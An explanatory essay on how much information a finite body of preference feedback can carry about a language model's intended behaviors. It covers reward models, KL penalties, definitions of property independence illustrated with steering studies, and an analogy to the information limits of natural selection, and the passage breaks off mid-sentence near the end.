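# How many independent behavioral properties a finite oversight signal can specify

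## How feedback trains a language model and what a bit measures

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a great deal of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. This training gives the model broad knowledge and many skills, but it does not determine how the model should respond to a request, because the text includes careful, careless, kind and rude answers. Developers therefore train the model further with feedback. People or other AI models compare, rate or criticize responses, or write principles for them, and an algorithm makes the favored kinds of response more likely. The oversight signal is all the feedback used in this training.

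The best-known method for training a language model with feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and reward, and an engineer writes the rule that sets the reward. In RLHF, the objective comes from human judgments instead (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can tell which of two answers helped them more.

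Preference labels, which are judgments that one of two responses to a prompt is better, cost money, so a developer can buy only a limited number. A developer might have a budget for 100,000 labels and want a model to have 20 behavioral properties, such as factual accuracy, short answers, frankness about uncertainty and equal treatment of political parties. A behavioral property is a feature of the model's responses that can be present or absent, or present to a degree, over a stated range of prompts. The budget is realistic. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the standard recipe from the period when ChatGPT appeared as using about 100,000 prompts with paired responses, and Tülu 3, a later and fully documented recipe, as using about a million pairs.

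The number of properties is k, here 20, and the number of labels is n, here 100,000. The developer needs to know how large k can get, for a given n, before the labels no longer determine every property. Raters usually judge a whole response at once, so a single label combines accuracy, length, tone and every other property on the list. The labels therefore do not usually divide into 5,000 for each property.

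### From a label to a change in behavior

Preference training usually starts from a model that can already follow instructions because developers have trained it on example answers. Here, "base model" means the model just before preference fine-tuning, though some writers use the term for the earlier model that has only learned to predict text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The developer gives the base model a prompt and draws two responses. These differ because the software picks each one at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns to all possible responses. A rater then reads both and chooses the one they prefer.

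Suppose a prompt asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner. Response A warns of bleeding in the first line and advises a call to the pharmacist. Response B gives the same warning at the end of four paragraphs. The rater picks A, and the label records only that choice, not whether the rater preferred A for its brevity, the placement of the warning or its tone. Some developers ask for more, such as a rating on an eight-point scale from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, but Lambert notes that they still reduce the rating to a binary choice for training. The chosen response may also be bad, because the rater only has to prefer it to the alternative, and both may be wrong.

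From the labels the developer trains a reward model, a network that scores responses with one number. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score. To connect scores with choices, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

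P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give A a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives A 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. During training, the network scores both responses in a labeled pair, and the formula converts the gap into a probability for the choice the rater made. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to raise that probability. Over many pairs, the scores come to predict which response raters would choose, even between responses that no rater has compared.

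A reward model's prediction of which answer people will prefer depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Adding ten points to both changes no prediction, as Lambert points out, so the scale has no fixed zero and no mark for "good enough." Rafailov and colleagues prove that this does no harm, because two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt lead to the same trained model. For a developer who wants to specify 20 properties, it matters more that each answer gets only a single score. An accurate but rambling answer and a crisp but slightly mistaken one can receive the same score, and the next stage of training receives only that score.

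In that stage, reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses to a fresh set of prompts and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then shifts the language model toward responses that score well. No human reads these responses. Left alone, the process can push the model into strange territory where the reward model's scores no longer track what raters would choose, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The algorithm maximizes the average of

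reward − β × (KL divergence from the base model),

where KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution of responses has moved from the base model's, and β sets the price of moving. A large β keeps the model close to where it started.

This objective has an exact solution, which multiplies the base model's probability of each response to a prompt by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the base model gives a short answer 20% of the time and a long one 80% of the time, and the reward model scores the short answer one point higher. With β at 0.5, the short answer's probability rises to 65%. With the same scores and β at 0.1, it passes 99.9%. A response with zero probability under the base model stays at zero however high its score. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* (2026) that some recent recipes, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5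 and Kimi K3, leave out the penalty. One can still measure how far such a model has moved from its base model.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model. They rearranged the exact solution to express a response's score as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the base model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. The algorithm can therefore train the language model directly on the same labeled pairs as before, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

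For some tasks, a program can judge the responses. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes the common setup, in which a response earns a reward of 1 if its mathematical answer matches the known one or its code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this has become the dominant way to give reasoning models their final training. The paper also describes a weakness in the usual algorithm, which learns by comparing several responses to the same prompt and so has no difference to learn from when all of them fail. Automatic checks work very well for mathematical accuracy, but no one has such a check for tact.

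### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Suppose an outsider knows the 20 properties under discussion but has no idea which of them the developer wants. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. Each yes-or-no answer about a property halves the number that remain, so 20 answers identify the developer's choice, which therefore contains 20 bits of information.

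Entropy extends this count to possibilities that are not equally likely. If the outcomes of X have probabilities p, the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p,

the average uncertainty, in bits, before anyone learns the outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, because most tosses come as no surprise, and a coin with two heads has none. A preference label has two possible values, so its entropy cannot exceed 1 bit, and the developer's 100,000 labels cannot hold more than 100,000 bits.

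Next to a wish list of 20 bits that looks lavish. Twenty ticks on a list, however, leave out most of what training has to settle, such as how short a short answer should be, and on which prompts. Nor does everything in a label concern the developer's wishes. Separating the part that does requires mutual information, which is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

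The last term is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Imagine that the developer wants one of four styles, all equally likely: short and formal, short and casual, long and formal, or long and casual. The choice among them holds 2 bits. A rater who knows the intended style compares two responses that differ only in length and picks the shorter. Two styles remain, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the label carried 1 bit about the style. About formality it carried nothing. Now let the two responses differ only in that one of them uses a table, a matter on which the developer has no view, and let the rater choose at random. That label still has a full bit of entropy, yet its mutual information with the intended style is zero. (Raters' mistakes also lower the figure.)

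KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. With P for the trained model and Q for the base model,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log₂(P / Q).

If the base model gives short answers half the time and the trained model gives them 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.53 bits. If the trained model always gives them, it is 1 bit. Swapping the two distributions in the first case gives 0.74 bits, so KL divergence is not symmetric and is a distance only in a loose sense. Machine-learning papers often use natural logarithms and report the result in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

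The rarer a response is, the more bits it takes to make a model give it every time. A response that the model gives once in 1,024 tries takes 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2^10. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* applies the same idea to optimization of any kind. The number of bits is the base-two logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that a random draw would do at least as well as the result.

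The simplest way to shift a model's output is to draw several responses and keep the one with the highest score. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that choosing the best of m responses produces a divergence from the base model of at most ln m − (m − 1)/m nats. For sixteen draws, the limit is 1.84 nats, or about 2.65 bits. Other researchers had used the formula as an exact value, but it is only an upper bound. If a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward favors 1, the formula grows without limit as m increases, while the true divergence never exceeds the one bit it would take for the selected output to always be 1.

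### What the feedback specifies and how far the model moves

Two easily confused quantities in this training are measured in bits. Specification information is how much information the feedback carries about which behavior the developer wants, defined formally as the mutual information between the feedback and the intended behavior. Selection pressure is how strongly training or sampling favors some responses over others, measured by the KL divergence from the base model.

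Suppose a base model ends one response in 1,024 with a list of sources. The developer wants the list either on every response or on none, and an outsider considers the two equally likely. One reliable label on a pair of responses that differ only in the list reveals which the developer wants, so it carries 1 bit of specification information in either case. The selection pressure, meaning how far the model has to move, is 10 bits per response if the developer wants the list. If the developer doesn't want it, the selection pressure is only 0.0014 bits per response, about 7,000 times less, because the model already omits the list almost all the time.

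One bit of feedback can lead to a shift of ten bits. Specification information is a total for the whole set of feedback, whereas the divergence is measured for each response and averaged over prompts, and training can apply one lesson to every response the model gives.

A developer can also increase the pressure on a model without specifying its behavior any further. After using all 100,000 labels, the developer can lower β, train for longer, or keep the best of 1,000 responses instead of the best of 16. Each of these can move the model further from its base, but none adds information about what the developer wants. Scoring ten million new responses with the reward model does not add any either. The reward model computes its scores from what it learned from the labels and from its earlier training on text, and more computation cannot produce information about the developer's wishes that those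 sources lack.

So the developer with 20 properties can fall short in two ways. The labels may leave some property open, in which case harder training only pushes the model further toward whichever interpretation of the labels it happened to learn. Or the labels may settle all 20, but a high β keeps the model so close to its starting point that the rarer properties hardly ever appear. In that case, buying more labels wastes money.

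## What makes behavioral properties independent

A developer can lengthen a list of behavioral properties without asking for anything new. "Short answers" and "no rambling" are two entries, but a model that satisfies one mostly satisfies the other. A list of 20 entries might contain only 12 independent properties. It might also contain 200, if "accurate" is a separate requirement in every subject. Counting how many properties a set of labels can specify therefore requires a definition of independence. At least four definitions are reasonable, and they give different counts.

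Warmth, factual accuracy, refusal of dangerous requests and brevity make a good test case because one experiment measured all four. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o make each one warmer while instructing it to preserve the content and factual accuracy. They then trained five language models on the rewritten responses. The training used example answers rather than preference labels, but it shows what else changes when a developer changes one property.

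### Four definitions

Two properties are statistically independent if knowing whether a response has one of them reveals nothing about the other. Let Xᵢ be 1 if a response from the base model has property i and 0 if it doesn't, over a stated range of prompts. The condition is

I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ) = 0,

and for a whole list of k properties it is that their joint entropy equals the sum of their separate entropies. Suppose half of a base model's responses are warm, and 70% of the warm ones are brief, against 30% of the rest. Warmth then reveals 0.12 bits about brevity, so the two are dependent. The range of prompts matters a great deal. On ordinary requests, a model that never refuses makes refusal trivially independent of brevity, because a constant reveals nothing. Add dangerous requests, which the model declines in one sentence, and the two become strongly dependent.

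A set of k properties is combinatorially independent if someone could write a response with each of the 2^k combinations of them. The four properties in the test case have 16 combinations, all of them possible. A refusal can be kind or curt, can be a line or a page long, and can cite a real law or an invented one, and a response that complies can vary in the same ways. "Brief" and "lists every known side effect" fail the test for a drug with 80 side effects, because no response can be both. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) use a similar all-combinations test in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* to measure how rich a class of reward functions is.

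If properties are statistically independent, and each is sometimes present and sometimes absent, then every combination has a nonzero probability, so the properties are also combinatorially independent. But combinatorially independent properties can still be correlated. For example, many short answers are accurate, but in Ibrahim and colleagues' data, each additional 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 percentage points lower.

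Checking properties two at a time isn't enough to establish independence under either definition. Suppose half of all responses are warm and, independently, half are accurate. Add a third property, "exactly one of warm and accurate." Any two of these properties are independent, but they also determine the third. Only four of the eight combinations can occur, so the list contains only two independent properties.

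The geometric definition concerns a model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Each list marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a direction for warmth, researchers usually subtract the average activations for cold texts from the average for warm texts. Adding that direction to the activations while the model writes, a technique called steering, tends to make the output warmer. Reward models also involve directions, since the layer that outputs the score typically takes a weighted sum of activations.

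Properties are geometrically independent if their directions differ. In the weak version, no direction is a combination of the others. In the strong version, every pair is at right angles, which means a cosine similarity of 0 on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) measured directions for personality traits. Extraversion and openness had a similarity of 0.68, so they are independent in the weak version but not in the strong one. Extraversion and conscientiousness had a similarity of 0.04, so they are independent in the weak version and nearly so in the strong one.

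Let bⱼ be the share of a model's responses that have property j. Under the causal definition, j is independent of i if training the model to raise bᵢ, by a stated method and amount, does not change bⱼ. Any change in bⱼ is interference. Property j can be independent of i even if i is not independent of j, so a full test has to train on each property in turn and measure all the others.

Warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. It also shortened responses from 877 characters to 734, but this explains little of the increase in errors, because 6.99 points remained after the researchers adjusted for length. The models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Of these three properties, only refusal looks causally independent of warmth, and the evidence for that comes from a single benchmark. When the researchers trained three of the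 models on cold rewrites of the same conversations, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.

### Where the definitions disagree

Warmth and accuracy are combinatorially independent but causally dependent. The models were trained on thousands of responses meant to be warm and as accurate as the originals, so the combination was plainly possible, yet the training made them less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues offer one possible explanation, which is that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, and a model trained on such text may reproduce that pattern. They suggest training on examples of warm disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. If that worked, the two properties would be causally independent under that training method.

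The linear representation hypothesis, a popular theory that models store concepts as directions, would make three of the definitions agree. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes a version by Park and colleagues in which two concepts are "causally separable" when every combination of their values is well defined. This is the combinatorial test, despite the word "causally". Under the theory, such concepts lie at right angles when angles are measured in a specially chosen way. According to *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the theory also assumes that a developer can intervene on each concept without disturbing the other.

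In one steering experiment, giving two traits perpendicular axes removed only part of the interference between them. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) studied warmth and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong. Steering Llama 2 7B Chat away from sycophancy cut its sycophancy score from 85 to 46, but also cut its warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Steering it toward warmth left sycophancy almost unchanged, at 84.5. The researchers then changed the coordinates so that each trait had its own perpendicular axis, and steered down on sycophancy and up on warmth together. Warmth reached 43, compared with 30 without the change of coordinates, but remained well below its original 61.5.

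Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, with 67 behaviors in three models. They steered each behavior that they could reliably move and had another model score all 67. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect. The cosine similarity of two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. It is the same whichever of the two behaviors is steered, so it cannot account for side effects that depend on which one is steered. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs like this.

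In the same study, the statistical and causal definitions of independence gave different results. In ordinary text, the strongest shared pattern accounted for only 8.6–10% of the variation in the 67 scores. Under steering, a single pattern, roughly elaborate versus terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects. The two percentages don't measure quite the same quantity, and steering is different from training. Still, someone who had only read the models' normal output would have greatly overestimated how many behaviors a developer could change separately.

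We also can't use geometry to count independent properties. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the number of neurons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, provided that few features are active at once. A layer can therefore hold exponentially more features than it has neurons, at nearly right angles to each other. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that even random concepts are nearly at right angles in a space with many dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude.

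A property may not even have one direction of its own. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted directions for five traits by two methods. For sentiment in a Llama model the two had a similarity of −0.54, so they pointed more apart than together, and yet the researchers judged their effects on the output equivalent. (Two directions that both did very little would also pass that test.)

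### One property or hundreds

Even with one definition fixed, the count depends on where one property stops and the next begins. Honesty can be a single property or hundreds of rules, such as telling a patient when the evidence is weak, telling a founder that the business plan doesn't add up, not inventing a source, and not praising a bad poem. A developer may want all of these or may want exceptions, and a model can follow some and break others. Accuracy split in this way in the warmth experiment. Most of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics but worse on the factual and medical questions, so accuracy there could be counted as one property or two.

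Looking inside a model does not settle how finely to divide its behavior into properties. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into a list of recognizable features, and the researcher sets the length of the list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give an example with three colors and three shapes. A short list has six features, one for each color and each shape, while a longer list has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square." In a real model, they found that an "Einstein" feature broke down into "scientist," "Germany" and "famous person," among others. They conclude that list size is a subjective choice. People who classify behavior from the outside face the same choice. *Values in the Wild* (2025) sorts the values that a model expresses in real conversations into five top-level categories, one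 of which, "practical values," accounts for 31.4%.

Whether properties are independent can depend on the vocabulary used to describe them. Suppose half of a model's responses are warm and 90% are accurate, independently. We could instead describe each response by whether it is warm and whether it is warm or accurate but not both. These two properties distinguish the same four kinds of response, but each now gives 0.53 bits of information about the other. Lee and colleagues recount a similar effect of vocabulary in a study of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers got 62–75% accuracy when they looked for a direction that separated black stones from white ones, and 99% when they looked for one that separated "my stone" from "your stone."

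The number of bits needed to pick one option stays the same when the vocabulary used to describe the options changes. Picking one of nine equally likely colored shapes takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, whether the list has six features or nine. Picking one of the four kinds of response takes 2 bits under either description.

### How long each description is

The number of properties in a specification is separate from the length of the description each one needs, though researchers sometimes conflate the two. "Under 50 words" and "medically accurate" are each one property, but a few lines of code define the first, while a definition of the second that assumed no prior knowledge would have to include much of medicine. In the comments on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an online essay arguing that values are learnable only if they have few dimensions, one reader cited evidence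 that a few directions in a model's activations can control whether it behaves well or badly across many subjects. Another replied that a model probably has a single direction for "elephant" too, but that sending one 16-bit number couldn't explain elephants to an alien who didn't already know what they are.

Prior knowledge shortens a description because the sender can point to a concept without spelling it out. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn this into a definition. For a task T and a target score δ, the complexity given a model θ is

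C(T_δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T.

Without access to θ, the program would have to contain everything the task requires, including the language. With it, the program can be tiny. On a test of grade-school mathematics, the models they tried scored between 2.6% and 29.6% before any adaptation, and a program of 4,358 bits, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text, brought the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Further training shortens the description again. The smaller Olmo3-7B took about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score when it had only learned to predict text. After its developers had trained it to follow instructions and reason, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. (That training included examples from the same test's training set, which may explain part of the drop.)

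### Bits given the base model

The most defensible way to measure a developer's wishes is by the number of bits needed to specify the intended behavior, given what the base model already represents. Suppose honesty comes up in 300 kinds of situation. If the developer wants honesty in all of them and the base model already has a concept of it, selecting that concept from 1,000 equally likely candidates takes about 10 bits and specifies the behavior in all 300. Three exceptions add about 22 bits, because there are about 4.5 million ways to choose 3 situations out of 300. An arbitrary pattern of honesty and dishonesty would take 300 bits. These figures are the same whether honesty is counted as one property or 300.

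The same unit also measures what feedback supplies. If each possible wish has a known probability, the best code's average description length is within one bit of the entropy. The feedback must carry specification information equal to that entropy to identify the wish completely.

The best objection is that the length of the shortest description is uncomputable, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove. Any program researchers find gives only an upper bound. They can show that a behavior needs at most 4,358 bits, but not that it needs at least 1,000, and proving that a set of labels is too small requires a lower bound. The figure also depends on the programming language, up to a constant. Vergara-Browne and colleagues counted in Python and left out the length of its libraries. The constant hardly matters when programs run to megabytes, but it could be much larger than a 20-bit description of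 the desired properties. The figure for the same properties also changes with each new base model.

A developer can compute a figure by listing a finite set of candidate behaviors, giving each a probability and calculating the entropy. The choice of candidates still depends on what counts as one property, so leaving out partial honesty, for example, reduces the figure from 300 bits to 1. But the list puts that assumption in writing, where others can dispute it, while a bare count of properties leaves it unstated. The 20 properties on the developer's list come to 20 bits only if the base model already represents all of them, the developer wants each either everywhere or nowhere, and all combinations are equally likely.

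## How much natural selection can specify

A preference label reduces everything about a response to one choice, and natural selection similarly reduces everything about an animal to whether it leaves offspring. That one outcome has to shape eyes, livers and instincts all at once. Geneticists have been trying since the 1950s to work out how much this kind of selection can specify. Some concluded that a species gains at most about one bit per generation, and others that it can gain thousands.

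### Haldane's cost of selection

J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of population genetics, calculated the price of a single genetic change in *The Cost of Natural Selection*, a 1957 paper that appears in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990). Suppose the environment changes and a rare gene variant becomes useful. It spreads because individuals without it die more often. If a share q of the population lacks the variant, and lacking it raises the risk of death by s, selection kills a share sq of the population in each generation. Meanwhile q falls by about sq(1 − q). Adding up the deaths until everyone has the variant gives

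total deaths ÷ population size = ∫ sq dt = ∫ dq / (1 − q) = −ln p₀,

where p₀ is the variant's frequency at the start. The strength of selection cancels out, because stronger selection kills more individuals per generation but finishes sooner. A variant that starts at one in 10,000 costs 9.2 times the population, whether its effect on the animal is dramatic or barely visible.

That figure is for organisms with one copy of each gene. For those with two, Haldane estimated that replacing a gene takes 10 to 100 times as many deaths from selection as there are individuals in the population, and he used 30 as a representative value. A species that replaces one gene every 300 generations then loses about 30/300, or 10%, of its fitness, which he considered plausible. One replacement every 7.5 generations would leave it with 2% of its fitness, probably too little to survive. At the slower rate, two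 species that differ in 1,000 genes need at least 300,000 generations to diverge.

In this calculation, selecting several genes at once doesn't reduce the total number of selective deaths required. Three variants that each occur once in 10,000 individuals occur together once in a trillion, and the logarithm of a trillion is three times the logarithm of 10,000. Haldane expected his conclusions to need "drastic revision."

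Several critics questioned when the cost applies. In *Natural selection and gene substitution*, Kimura and Crow report William Feller's objection that the cost could be much lower because Haldane had neglected changes in population size. The geneticist Joseph Felsenstein argued that a useful variant imposes no cost if the environment has stayed the same. According to Frozen Evolution's *Haldane's dilemma applies only to hard selection*, the problem disappears when individuals compete with each other, because many would have died anyway.

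Truncation selection, in which individuals compete and only those above a cutoff reproduce, undermines the calculation more directly. On Haldane's assumptions, if each of 100 genes independently kills 10% of the population, about 0.003% survive. If truncation removes the worse half, half survive regardless of the number of genes, because each death removes an individual with more bad variants than average. But each gene then has less influence on who dies. Breeders face the same dilution when they select for several traits. Natural selection also doesn't rank candidates and apply a cutoff, though a breeder or a developer with a reward model can.

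### One bit per generation, or thousands

Motoo Kimura (1961) converted Haldane's count of selective deaths into bits in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*. He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance, so spreading a variant from one in 10,000 individuals to the whole population adds log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. Haldane's count for the same change, divided by the population size, is the natural logarithm of 10,000, so a number of deaths equal to the population size corresponds to 1.44 bits. Using his estimate of how many such deaths species sustain per generation, Kimura calculated that selection adds about 0.29 bits per generation, and has added about 100 million bits since the start of the Cambrian period 500 million years ago.

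Robert Worden derived an upper limit in 1995 and restated it in a postscript, *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022). He counts only information that shows up in observable traits. A species that goes from half blue eyes and half brown to all blue gains one bit, and so does one that halves the spread of its body weights. If each pair has b offspring on average, the long-run gain cannot exceed about

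log₂(b/2) bits per generation.

If each pair has four offspring, natural selection can specify at most 1 bit. That limit covers all of the species' traits combined, so any one organ typically gets a small fraction of a bit.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of L bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles in each generation, and only the fitter half survives. If new variety comes only from mutation, the population gains up to about 1 bit per generation. With recombination, where each child mixes the genomes of two parents, it can gain on the order of √L bits per generation.

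The gain from each round of selection depends on the spread of fitness within the population. Random genomes of L bits average L/2 good bits, with a standard deviation of √L/2. Keeping the fitter half raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√L. For L = 1,000, the first round raises the average from 500 good bits to 513. Recombination then shuffles the survivors' genes, which restores the spread, so the next round can gain about as much. Without recombination, good variants that arise in different lineages can't come together in one descendant.

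The number of good bits in a genome differs from the amount of information it contains about which values are good. A random genome already has 500 of its 1,000 positions right but contains no such information. After one round, each position is right 51.3% of the time, which is only 0.46 bits of information over the whole genome. The gains then accelerate. In a very large population where every child draws each gene independently from all the survivors, ten rounds bring each position to 62% and the total to 45 bits, and about 60 rounds bring the total to nearly 1,000. That is an average of 16 bits per round, so MacKay's result also holds under this stricter count.

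Worden objects in the postscript that MacKay never defines information in terms of observable traits, and that "good bits" mean something only to an observer who already knows which they are. Worden's main objection is to treating fitness as a sum. A cell's chain of chemical reactions stops if a single enzyme fails, so fitness is closer to a product, and nobody could build a working protein by improving one DNA letter at a time in any order. In Worden's example, a new organ takes 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. It evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each worth 2%. Each stage needs about 130 generations to spread from one individual in 16 to half the population, so the organ takes about 1,300 generations, at 0.03 bits per generation.

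The example assumes that the stages must spread one after another. If the ten stages were useful separately, recombination would let them spread together, in about 130 generations. Many traits are nearly additive, though Worden is surely right that proteins and eyes aren't. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) note in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* that genome studies commonly find traits that depend on many genes with small effects. The speed of selection therefore depends on whether partial progress improves fitness.

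### The 25-megabyte ceiling

*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) builds on Worden's argument to try to calculate the total information a genome can hold. If two parents have 16 children and only 2 survive to breed, selection keeps one in eight, which is 3 bits per generation. Yudkowsky estimated about 1 bit for mammals, because selection is never perfect, and stressed that this is the total for the whole gene pool.

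The ceiling came from copying errors. Mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in 100 million per generation. A harmful mutation keeps being passed on until it kills a carrier, so each one causes one death on average, however harmful it is. Yudkowsky concluded that 1 bit of selection per generation could protect about 100 million letters. At 2 bits each, those letters hold 25 megabytes, or about 3% of the human genome. One objection from readers was that many mutations do no harm, though a position where several letters work equally well also stores less information.

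Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check the argument, and it did not produce the predicted result. Wei Dai rewrote it and found that the amount of information that selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky added a note withdrawing the 25-megabyte calculation, but he still thought that roughly one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution.

*Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, a later wiki page that he wrote with others, explains the mistake. Even if removing a mutation takes a death, one death can remove many mutations. If the average individual carries M harmful mutations, individuals in the worse half of the population carry about √M more than those in the better half. Removing the worse half can therefore offset about √M new mutations per generation. For a genome of L letters with a mutation rate of u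 per letter, the two balance when uL = √L, so L = 1/u². For mammals that is 10^16 letters, about three million times the length of the human genome. The estimate assumes random mating and perfect removal of the least fit, so it doesn't show that the whole genome is meaningful, but it does remove this reason for thinking that most of it can't be.

Watkins's *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* derives the inverse-square law from a thought experiment. Alice, a geneticist in prison, can send messages to Bob only by breeding flies. Her message is the rule she uses to choose which flies breed. Bob catches one fly from the final generation, sequences its genome and works out the rule. Watkins measures the mutual information between the rule and the genome, which is specification information in the same sense used for feedback.

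If Alice uses a short genome and keeps every position correct, the limit is about 0.69/u bits. With recombination and a very long genome, in which each position is only slightly more likely than chance to match its target, the limit is about 0.11/u². At one error per thousand letters (u = 0.001), the short genome can hold roughly 690 bits and the long one roughly 115,000. The long genome works like an error-correcting code, in which many unreliable symbols together carry a reliable message. Without recombination, a population of N flies can carry only on the order of (log N)/u bits, however long the genome is.

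### A bound that counts every parent

Hledík and colleagues ask how many traits selection can optimize. Possible candidates include the activity of every gene in every type of cell, which already makes a very long list. They compare evolution under selection with evolution under chance and mutation alone. For any variable U, such as an animal's weight,

D(U) = Σ ψ(u) log₂[ψ(u)/φ(u)],

where ψ(u) is the probability of the value u with selection and φ(u) is its probability without. This is KL divergence again, with unselected evolution in the place of the base model. If selection fixes ten DNA letters and leaves the rest to chance, D is 20 bits.

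They define this quantity at three levels. X is the makeup of the population, meaning the frequency of every genotype in it. G is the genotype of one individual drawn at random, and Z is that individual's phenotype, its observable traits. The three are related by

D(X) ≥ D(G) ≥ D(Z).

The proof uses the fact that one can split the divergence for X and G together in two ways:

D(X) + D(G | X) = D(G) + D(X | G).

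For a given population makeup, drawing an individual works the same way with or without selection, so D(G | X) is zero. D(X | G) cannot be negative, so D(X) is at least as large as D(G). The same argument applies to genotype and phenotype. Selection therefore cannot specify traits more precisely than it controls the makeup of the population.

The limit on the gain in one generation is

ΔD(X) ≤ cN⟨C⟩, with C = Σ x w log₂ w.

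N is the population size, and c is the number of parents selected for each offspring, 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual. C measures variation in fitness. In its formula, x is a genotype's frequency, w is its fitness relative to the average, the sum runs over all genotypes, and the angle brackets denote an average over the population's possible states. C is the KL divergence between parents drawn with selection and parents drawn at random. If only the fitter half breeds, w is 2 for that half and 0 for the rest, so C is 1 bit. A sexual population of 1,000 could then gain up to 2,000 bits in a generation.

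Kimura's and Worden's bounds lacked the factor N. Selection steers every draw of a parent, and the draws can carry different information, so halving a population can convey more than a single yes-or-no choice. To derive the bound, Hledík and colleagues measure how far a population's whole history diverges from a history without selection. This divergence equals the information at the start plus the divergence that selection adds in each generation. It also equals the information at the end plus a term for selection's effects on the path that don't affect the outcome. That term can't be negative, so the information gained can't exceed the total divergence that selection adds.

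Strong selection wastes much of its control on the path to an outcome. Suppose one individual in a population of 100 carries a useful variant. By chance alone, its descendants would have a 1% chance of taking over the population. Selection could guarantee that they do by letting only that individual breed. This controls all 100 draws of a parent, which takes 6.6 bits per draw and 664 bits in total, but it determines only one outcome, worth 6.6 bits. Weak selection uses almost all of its control to change the odds of the outcome, and each unit of C can specify up to N bits instead of one.

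With a population of 10,000 and little variation in fitness, the bound would allow selection to accumulate 600 million bits, or 10% of the most the human genome can hold, in about a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing environments may have reversed earlier gains.

### Keeping information against mutation

Selection also has to work just to preserve what a species already has. Hledík and colleagues have no general bound for this, but they solve the case of a single gene with two variants. Under strong selection, the good variant is almost always present and the gene holds 1 bit. Each unit of C then maintains about 0.69/u bits, where u is the mutation rate. Under weak selection, it maintains

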